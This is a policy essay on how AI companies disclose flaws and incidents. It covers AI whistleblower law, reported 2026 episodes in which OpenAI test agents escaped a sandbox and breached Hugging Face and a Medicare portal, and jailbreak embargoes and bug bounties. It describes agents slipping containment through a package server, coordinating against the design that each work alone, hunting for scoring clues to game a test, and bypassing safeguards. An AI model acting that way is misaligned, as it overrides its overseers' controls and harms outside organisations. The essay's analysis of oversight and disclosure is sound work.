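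In their June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which thezvi reproduces, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that employees should use such a process first once it existed, but wanted staff to be free to go public until then. That would give employees something like the power to publish that outsiders have when they find a security flaw.

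Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that such disclosures could be outright dangerous. This is a serious objection to publishing details of an unfixed weakness, but a much weaker one to telling a director privately, especially if the message includes few details.

### What the law protects now

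Aschenbrenner probably had little legal protection when he wrote to the board. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, and poor security at an AI company is often legal.

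California's SB 53 goes further, but it protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. An employee who warned in 2023 that foreign spies could read OpenAI's internal messages would have struggled to meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk.

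SB 53 doesn't list directors or outside advisors among the protected recipients. A court might decide that directors qualify because they have authority over every employee, but an employee deciding whether to send them a memo can't count on that. The safer route is the anonymous internal channel that the act requires large developers to provide. However, developers only have to share its reports with directors once a quarter, which is slow for an unfixed weakness.

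Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025. It defines an AI security vulnerability as a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". The technology must be at least roughly as capable as the best systems of the time. The bill doesn't require any theft, lawbreaking or minimum number of deaths, so it would fit Aschenbrenner's warning about the theft of weights well.

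The definition fits a jailbreak badly, because a jailbreak lets someone misuse a model without acquiring it. An employee could rely on another part of the bill, which covers a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That part would protect someone who reasonably believed the company was neglecting a dangerous jailbreak. It is less clear that it would protect someone who reported the jailbreak the day it was discovered, before the company had a chance to respond.

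The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. It would also protect reports inside the company to supervisors and to anyone else "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. An executive who also sits on the board would qualify. An independent director plausibly would too, since the board can order an investigation, but the company could argue that such a director oversees the employer and doesn't work for it. Adding "or a member of its board" would make clear that independent directors qualify.

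Members of an unpaid advisory council and the three researchers who received Aschenbrenner's document would be even harder to fit into that wording. The bill forbids contracts that waive its protections, so a non-disclosure agreement could not take away an employee's protection for writing to a regulator. But that wouldn't help someone who sent the same information to an outside advisor. Paid contractors can be whistleblowers under the bill, so it might protect an outside evaluator whom the developer pays, but apparently not one who works for free.

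The bill had not become law by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the responsible committee in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still pushing for other additions to the defence bill in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

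If neither route succeeds before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. In the meantime, an employee who wants to warn an independent director about weak security depends largely on the company's promise not to retaliate.

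## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents: who was told, and when

In 2023 OpenAI's executives knew about the breach and chose whom to tell. In July 2026 the company's own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face. Staff in several parts of OpenAI had seen signs of trouble over the previous six weeks, but nobody connected them. As far as the public record shows, directors learned of the intrusion only afterwards.

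The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They had to install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet, and agents found ways to make it pass on their requests. They also left messages there for one another, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, which led some of them to Hugging Face.

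The table shows who learned what. Most of it comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, so it is largely the company's own account of its conduct.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and one uses the message board | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop | The responders on call |
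| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders and their leaders, who do not realise what the message board means |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory to its maker | JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | Nobody new |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion |
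| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role without naming Artifactory | The public; OpenAI says it is regularly briefing its board's safety committee |
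| 27 July | JFrog announces a fix | JFrog's customers and the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory and says agents also got into accounts on four other services | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, including the signals from May and June | The public |

On 27 June the responders on call understood more than their leaders would a week later. They had worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but they still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI gives no reason. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so the responders may have thought that nothing unusual was happening. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own server, which was not one of the test's targets.

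According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered on 5 July. Evidently, neither the observation from late May nor what the responders learned on 27 June had reached them. They treated the problem as a break-in at one server. Their staff blocked the route that the agents had used, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the server. Testing restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

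OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but it uses "should have" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day. "Should have" seems right for 27 June, when responders had both the alert and an explanation for it. It is less clearly right for late May, because OpenAI describes only briefly what the team saw. Around then, agents also used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't said whether the team noticed, and it has no evidence linking that activity to the July breach.

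On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Once it understood what had happened, it acted quickly. It began stopping ExploitGym within six hours of the alert on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

### Withholding the product's name

OpenAI handled the flaws in Artifactory much as CERT/CC recommends. It told JFrog about the first one on 6 July, a day after responders found the compromise. From 8 July, agents used a different flaw to get online, and OpenAI had reported that one too by 21 July. In its public statement that day, while JFrog was still working on a patch, OpenAI (2026) described the product only as third-party software that acted as a proxy and cache for package registries.

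Many other companies run Artifactory on their own servers. If OpenAI had named it on 21 July, attackers would have known where to look while those companies had no fix to install. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), first published on 27 July, announced a fix for all customers. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, and it told those who host the software themselves which version to install. From then on, keeping the name secret would have hurt these self-hosting customers instead of protecting them, because they needed to know that the upgrade was urgent. OpenAI named Artifactory on 28 July.

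The embargo on the software's name lasted a week after OpenAI's announcement, close to the seven days that Google's policy allows for flaws under active attack. Few products fit the description in OpenAI's statement, so a knowledgeable reader could have guessed the name. OpenAI could have described the software more vaguely, but then other companies that test AI agents would have learned less about what to check.

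Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that Hugging Face's account of the attack also left out the name, and treated this as a reason to demand more detail from OpenAI. The omission looks more like a properly observed embargo. Hugging Face published its account on 27 July, the same day JFrog announced the fix.

JFrog's account is more favorable than OpenAI's. In a 5 August update, it wrote that OpenAI had a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event". But agents first took administrator control on 26 June, and OpenAI did not rebuild the server until 6 July. Even if JFrog was counting from the outage on 4 July, agents found another way out two days after the rebuild. JFrog sells the product, so it has a reason to stress how fast it was repaired.

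OpenAI could have told its directors what the agents had done without breaking the embargo, which covered the flaws. On 6 July, it could have sent them a limited notice that agents under test had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal server, and that management planned to restart the tests the next day. It could have done so without naming any product or describing any method. Directors could then have asked why management was confident that the agents would not get out again.

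JFrog heard about the flaw within a day because security teams customarily report a software flaw to the software's owner. No similar custom covered the agents' behaviour, which JFrog couldn't fix. The agents kept looking for other routes after OpenAI closed the first one, so a report to the vendor dealt with only part of the problem. About eight weeks passed between the late-May observation and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the breach.

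OpenAI was willing to discuss such escapes in public. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had described a separate incident on 20 July, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The full account of the Hugging Face attack took until 26 August. The embargo can't explain that delay, because JFrog's fix had come a month earlier. The better explanation is that OpenAI was still investigating. It published updates during that month and presented a reconstruction at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August.

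### What the Safety and Security Committee heard

OpenAI's account mentions its Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay a model's release, only when describing events after the discovery. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new infrastructure controls "and their impact". Those controls were slowing research, so the briefings may have been mostly about that slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that the committee was overseeing the company's review. The technical report adds that OpenAI's investigation and repairs went through its usual safety governance, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management and the committee provides independent oversight for the board.

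No public source shows that anyone told the committee about the late-May observation, the alert of 27 June or the compromise found on 5 July. Someone may have done so, since companies seldom publish what they tell their directors. But the leaders handling the July compromise knew less than some of the responders, so they could not have told the committee everything. Those responders had decided that the test could continue, so they had little reason to think that directors should hear about it.

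With this information, the committee could have asked management to keep the cyber tests closed until someone explained how agents got online in May and took over a server in June. Forlini notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the month when agents running on that model took part in the attack. The committee might reasonably have let the release go ahead, since the public version had safeguards that the tested version lacked, and a different model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

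Under its plan for improving its response, OpenAI will define the behaviour that staff must escalate, according to severity, and the teams that must take part. It will also decide who can pause a test and who coordinates notices to affected outsiders. The plan does not cover when the committee should hear about an incident, although OpenAI could have a separate rule for that.

Severity may also be the wrong trigger for telling the board. The staff who saw the most on 27 June did not think it was serious enough to stop the test, so they probably would not have thought it serious enough to tell a board. A rule based on plain facts would leave less to their judgement. For example, OpenAI could notify the committee whenever a model under test reaches the internet without permission, or whenever staff continue a test after a genuine security alert.

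A more directly relevant change is that OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule responders should have stopped the test, provided that the alert counted as severe. However, OpenAI applied the rule to a newer system that monitors the written reasoning models produce as they work, and a different security tool raised the June alert.

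### What METR and Redwood could see and publish

OpenAI also brought in outside evaluators after the discovery, agreeing terms with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood, published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

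They received roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than a million entries from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had put off limits even to its own researchers. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any more data they wanted.

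OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the evaluators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms of their work. The private version they gave OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the evaluators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained and used. The evaluators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

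That statement is valuable because OpenAI did not write it. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts for the evaluators' first two visits, and a check suggested that these covered only a small part of the attack. After the evaluators described the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much fuller set. OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, but the evaluators concluded that the agents were mainly after clues about how the test was scored.

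The scope of the work limited the evaluators more than the redactions did. OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions about which models were involved and what the agents did and why. OpenAI requested one of these, whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. They agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The events in May were also out of scope.

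Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the evaluators to 7–13 July. The evaluators said the window opened on 26 June but that nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the server, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

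So the evaluators could not test the part of the table that matters most for oversight, which covers who inside OpenAI knew what in May and June. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. There are good reasons to redact an unfixed flaw or a trade secret, but the date a responder told a manager about an alert would be no use to an attacker. Security is therefore a poor reason to keep that date from an outside evaluator.

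The evaluators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator who depends on a company's invitation faces similar pressure, so a board that relies on such a report should ask who chose the questions.

### Warnings from employees and researchers

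On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's reprint of the story. The Times had seen the messages, but its evidence that no new security measures followed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

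Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising safety issues, and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster". These statements do not address the claim that executives put the release schedule first.

OpenAI's own findings support the two employees' point about a gap in its monitoring, which the company closed only after the attack. It had already built a system to monitor models' written reasoning but had not applied it to the tests involved in the attack. OpenAI now says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is favourable because OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident.

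The emails also make the leaders' ignorance on 5 July harder to excuse. Executives may not have known about the message board, but they had heard that nobody was watching the tests closely enough to find one. According to employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman was not closely involved. A director who asked only Altman about security might therefore have learned very little. There is no public evidence that the emails reached any director, and an employee who knew that Leopold Aschenbrenner had received a warning for writing to the board in 2023 might have hesitated to send them there.

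Outside researchers had trouble getting through as well. IT之家's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story, reports that in July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into its systems. The flaw would have let an attacker read everything employees wrote on Slack. OpenAI first objected to how Hacktron had tested it, and Stuckey complained in a shared channel about how far the researchers had gone. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

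The 2023 hacker had also got into OpenAI's internal messaging. Directors who heard then that the problem was solved would have had good reason to want to know about Hacktron's report, even without its details.

The other case involved the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit. In September it reported a flaw that would let someone who had already compromised a device read the user's ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report went unanswered until he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at OpenAI, who got it to the right engineers. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and acknowledged it in its release notes without giving technical detail. It could reasonably leave out the detail, but a reporting channel should also work for people who don't know anyone at the company. These are the researchers' accounts, and Pusateri's claim of immediate action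 contradicts them.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later depending on the August date. Hugging Face had heard the day OpenAI made the connection, and JFrog a day after OpenAI found its server compromised.

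OpenAI may have needed time to establish what had happened. Its staff were reviewing millions of past runs that summer, and a suspicious entry in an old log can be a false alarm. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it was certain, once it judged that its agents were probably involved, and comparing information with Hugging Face helped to confirm that they were.

An embargo can't justify the wait either. It might have justified keeping the incident from the public until the portal was secure, but not from the government, which runs the portal. If the agents got in through a flaw in the portal, the government should have been among the first to know. If they used somebody's exposed password, the government was the party that could cancel it and check what else the account had opened. The US reporting rules for AI developers probably set no deadline for such a notice, so OpenAI was largely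 free to choose its own.

On 28 July OpenAI had told the public that it knew of no other activity by its models on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, since accessing a portal need not do much harm. The technical report of 26 August does not mention Medicare, either because the incident was unrelated or because OpenAI had not yet discovered it. But directors who had relied on the July statement needed an update as soon as the company learned of access to a government system, even if it could not yet say how serious it was.

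The public learned later than the government did. In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' activity on US government websites. By then the company had found that a model had got round its new safeguards and reached the internet, and that earlier cases of unauthorised access had gone unnoticed. It paused training of its most capable models. It remains unclear when federal officials first heard about the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had told the FBI, but Forlini could not establish whether or when it had, and the FBI declined to comment.

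### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The public therefore heard about the earliest of these tests three to four months late, roughly twice the gap between the first sightings at OpenAI and its announcement. But the delays may have had different causes. DT Next describes the attacks by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta as happening without the companies' knowledge, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen agents online in May and traced an alert to them in June. A deadline for telling directors starts when staff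 notice something, so it cannot help if they notice nothing. In that case, directors need to know how closely anyone is watching the tests, which is what the two OpenAI employees had tried to tell their executives.

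## Reporting jailbreaks: flaws that may have no patch

OpenAI could name Artifactory once JFrog had released a version that closed the flaws. Jailbreaks rarely have such a clear fix date, because a reworded prompt may still work after the developer has blocked the original. Anyone who promises to keep a jailbreak secret until the developer fixes it may have to keep it secret indefinitely.

### Why a jailbreak resists repair

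Training makes a model likely to refuse a dangerous request, but no particular line of code forbids the answer. The developer can test only some of the ways someone might phrase the request, so a fix reduces the share of attacks that succeed, but seldom to zero. OpenAI has excluded jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty since the programme opened in April 2023. Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme, wrote that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023).

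In July 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities found that they could make ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised during training, including strangers' contact details. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. They argued that OpenAI could easily block the particular prompt, but that this would not repair the flaw, because the model would still contain the memorised text and another prompt might extract it.

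This wasn't strictly a jailbreak, since the team was trying to extract memorised text, not forbidden answers, but fixing it posed the same problem. The embargo ended on a set date, and nobody had to prove that the flaw was gone. Publishing was tolerable partly because much of the text was probably already on the web. The decision to publish on day 90 would be much harder if the flaw let people get weapons instructions.

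Blocking one jailbreak also leaves similar ones open, as happens with flaws in ordinary software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks the user's permission before running commands, and there are several known ways to bypass that request. In its public bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic describes a project to fix the whole group and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates in the meantime. A developer retraining a model against a family of jailbreaks is in a similar position. If it lets the first finder publish as soon as the reported prompt stops working, readers get a starting point for finding variants.

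Some jailbreaks also work on other companies' models, and companies differ greatly in how well their models resist them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, ran 1,500 attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological or cyber attacks.

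| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

An embargo would have done little for the two weaker models, because the techniques were already public and other developers had already defended against them. The companies behind those two models had not done the engineering work, or were unwilling to do it. With a new technique, the gap between developers causes a different problem. Suppose the technique works on all four models and two companies block it within a week. If the finder waits for the slowest company, the technique may stay secret for months, but if the finder publishes after the first repair, attackers can use it on the models that are still vulnerable. FAR.AI also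 points out that attackers can take a request that one model refuses to another model.

### What can replace "patched"

A developer and a finder can agree in advance to end secrecy once a mitigation has pushed the attack's success rate below a chosen level. That rate means little unless they also specify how many tries the attacker gets. If the tries are independent, CERT/CC's leak formula also gives the chance that at least one succeeds. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and one that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance in a hundred tries.

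So a developer can gain as much protection by noticing repeated attempts and closing the account as by improving the model. Anthropic describes roughly this approach for Fable 5. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones by monitoring. It now requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and mitigate jailbreaks, which has made some customers unhappy. A jailbreak success rate measured on the model alone would understate this protection because it leaves out monitoring, but assuming perfect monitoring would overstate it.

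Published thresholds vary a lot. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a user's AI agent reads. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. That threshold is sensible for screening reports but would be a poor test of a repair, since an attack that works 49% of the time has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, reports a more useful figure, the success rate over repeated attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon by prompt injection 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained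 pressure, so a rate measured on single questions could make a repair look better than it is.

A model may still have a universal jailbreak even if testers find none. If *n* randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's method included 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model. None succeeded on Fable 5, so a rate of 0.3% is still possible. At that rate, another thousand attacks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one universal jailbreak. The true rate for these documented techniques may be far lower, but the test can't establish that, and it doesn't cover unpublished techniques. FAR.AI treats its standard as a minimum.

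Success rates also do not measure how much harm a successful jailbreak would do. When Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale for Fable 5, it acknowledged that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reported that the company had begun work on a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released a version that is open for comment until 21 December.

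According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors using this Jailbreak Rating Framework score four things from zero to three: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The combined score gives a rating from low to critical. The first score counts most and limits how far the others can raise or lower the rating. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would score zero on it if criminals already sell that service. One that gives an attacker nearly everything an unprotected model could do would score three.

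Under this method a jailbreak can become less serious without being fixed, because it is compared with other tools, and those improve. This suggests that an embargo could also end once the jailbreak offers attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The danger is that the alternative may be a competitor's badly protected model. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro easy to break, so a developer could argue that its own jailbreaks add little. The least careful company would then set the standard for the others. The framework so far covers only cyber attacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it during the consultation.

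Even so, a common scale would help with limited notice, because an outside evaluator could use a published method to recalculate management's rating and tell directors if the result differs.

A set date is especially useful because it needs no agreement about rates or ratings. The 2023 extraction team could name the publication date on the day it wrote to OpenAI. But a published jailbreak may be a complete attack, so the disclosure on that date can be partial. The developer could reveal that the jailbreak exists, how serious it is, and how often it worked before and after the mitigation, and would have to say if it had made no progress. It could give the technical details only to people who can test the claim.

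Withdrawing a model is certain to stop the attack on that model, as long as the developer runs it on its own servers. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 is the prominent example. Every user loses the service, including the overwhelming majority who never tried to misuse it, so withdrawal makes sense only in the worst cases. The flaw may still need to be kept secret afterward, because the same technique may work on a competitor's model or on the developer's next release. A developer also can't withdraw a model whose weights it has released.

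### Where developers take reports

In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal way of paying independent researchers for safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was about to test an invitation-only programme for universal jailbreaks, run with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. A later round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for breaking unreleased safeguards. Testing before release avoids most of the embargo problem, because a jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard endangers no one until the safeguard is released.

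Anthropic and OpenAI now handle jailbreaks separately from ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's security bounty directs jailbreak reports to a feedback form and pays nothing for them. Its newer Safety Bug Bounty also excludes them, though the company runs private campaigns on particular harms. In July 2026, OpenAI turned one of these campaigns into a permanent private programme for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's public bounty directs jailbreak reports to an email address, but the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays selected participants for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

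| Programme | Jailbreaks | Top reward | What the finder must keep secret, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty, rules of November 2025 | Excluded | $20,000 | Details of the flaw, until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal, biological | $50,000 | Whatever the non-disclosure agreement covers |
| Anthropic's public bounty, May 2026 | Excluded | Varies | Even the flaw's existence, until Anthropic confirms in writing; no deadline |
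| Anthropic's Model Safety bounty, March 2026 | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Any jailbreak, including resolved ones, unless Anthropic consents; no end date |

OpenAI's 90-day figure is better read as its last known aim than as a firm current commitment. It appeared in OpenAI's disclosure policy in April 2023 and was still in the bounty rules in November 2025. By June 2026 the policy page no longer contained it and referred readers to the bounty page for the rules. In a policy on numbering software flaws, OpenAI (2025) promises to agree a disclosure timeline with the finder once "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place", but gives no number of days.

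Even at its clearest, OpenAI's aim was weaker than a Project Zero deadline, because a researcher who reported a flaw still needed the company's permission to publish on day 91. A researcher who published without permission could lose OpenAI's "safe harbor", its promise not to take legal action over good-faith research.

It's also doubtful that the 90-day aim ever covered jailbreaks. OpenAI's safe harbor covers model-behaviour research that follows its bounty policy, which requires confidentiality. But the 90 days are part of a process for security reports that doesn't accept jailbreaks. Someone who sent a jailbreak through the feedback form could reasonably conclude that they had to keep it confidential with no set end date.

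The private bounties impose the longest secrecy on the most dangerous findings. There is a good case for this while a universal jailbreak still works, particularly one that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The case is much weaker for resolved jailbreaks, which Anthropic's confidentiality rules also cover. Researchers who never see the old jailbreak or its repair can't check whether the repair lasted, or recognise a new jailbreak as a variant. Anthropic could describe old findings in general terms without printing a usable prompt. The programme's terms let it publish whatever participants submit, but participants need permission to do the same.

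The same imbalance affects overseers. Under the agreement's published terms, a participant who thought Anthropic was neglecting a dangerous jailbreak could not describe it to an outside evaluator without consent, although Anthropic could describe it to anyone. Its directors and trustees therefore learn of such a flaw only if somebody inside the company passes the report on. Anthropic has already loosened a similar restriction on its Glasswing partners. An equivalent exception for jailbreaks could let participants report them to a few named recipients, such as a government testing institute and a board safety committee, but not publish them.

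### One jailbreak, several developers

Members of Anthropic's private bounty get conflicting instructions when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company, and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws elsewhere. But bounty members may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without express consent. A member could claim that a competitor's flaw is separate. A cautious member would ask Anthropic first, and the competitor would stay exposed until Anthropic answered.

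In March 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of co-authors argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that the reporting of AI flaws lagged far behind that of software security flaws, and that jailbreaks which transfer between providers made the matter urgent. They wanted developers to accept standard reports under clear rules for researchers, run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of flaw, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also called for shared infrastructure for passing each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The paper did not include a trial of such a system.

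In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then built a reporting system of this kind. They compared 12 existing systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The security researchers among the experts tested prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had found earlier.

The survey suggests why a finder might give up on reporting a flaw. MITRE's form has 53 fields and OpenAI's security form has seven, so a report written for one form won't work for another. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but recipients don't pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact every affected company. Longpre and colleagues think the confusion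 contributes to people posting jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

FLARE-AI produces one standard report and, if the finder wishes, sends it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. It requires only six answers, then asks further questions based on the type of flaw. Finders can also download the report and send it out themselves, in which case the system stores nothing. The developers that took part include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and CERT/CC is among the coordinators.

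This works much better for multiple vendors than for embargoes. Longpre and colleagues mark their system as allowing anonymity and coordination, but not as a route to public disclosure, which appears to leave the finder and the recipients to choose the publication date. If three developers receive a report of the same jailbreak on the same day and don't agree on a date, the first to announce a repair alerts attackers that the other two may still be vulnerable. Someone has to propose a common date and hold the companies to it. CERT/CC already does this for software, so it's the obvious candidate, though it would need a substitute for the patch, like those discussed above.

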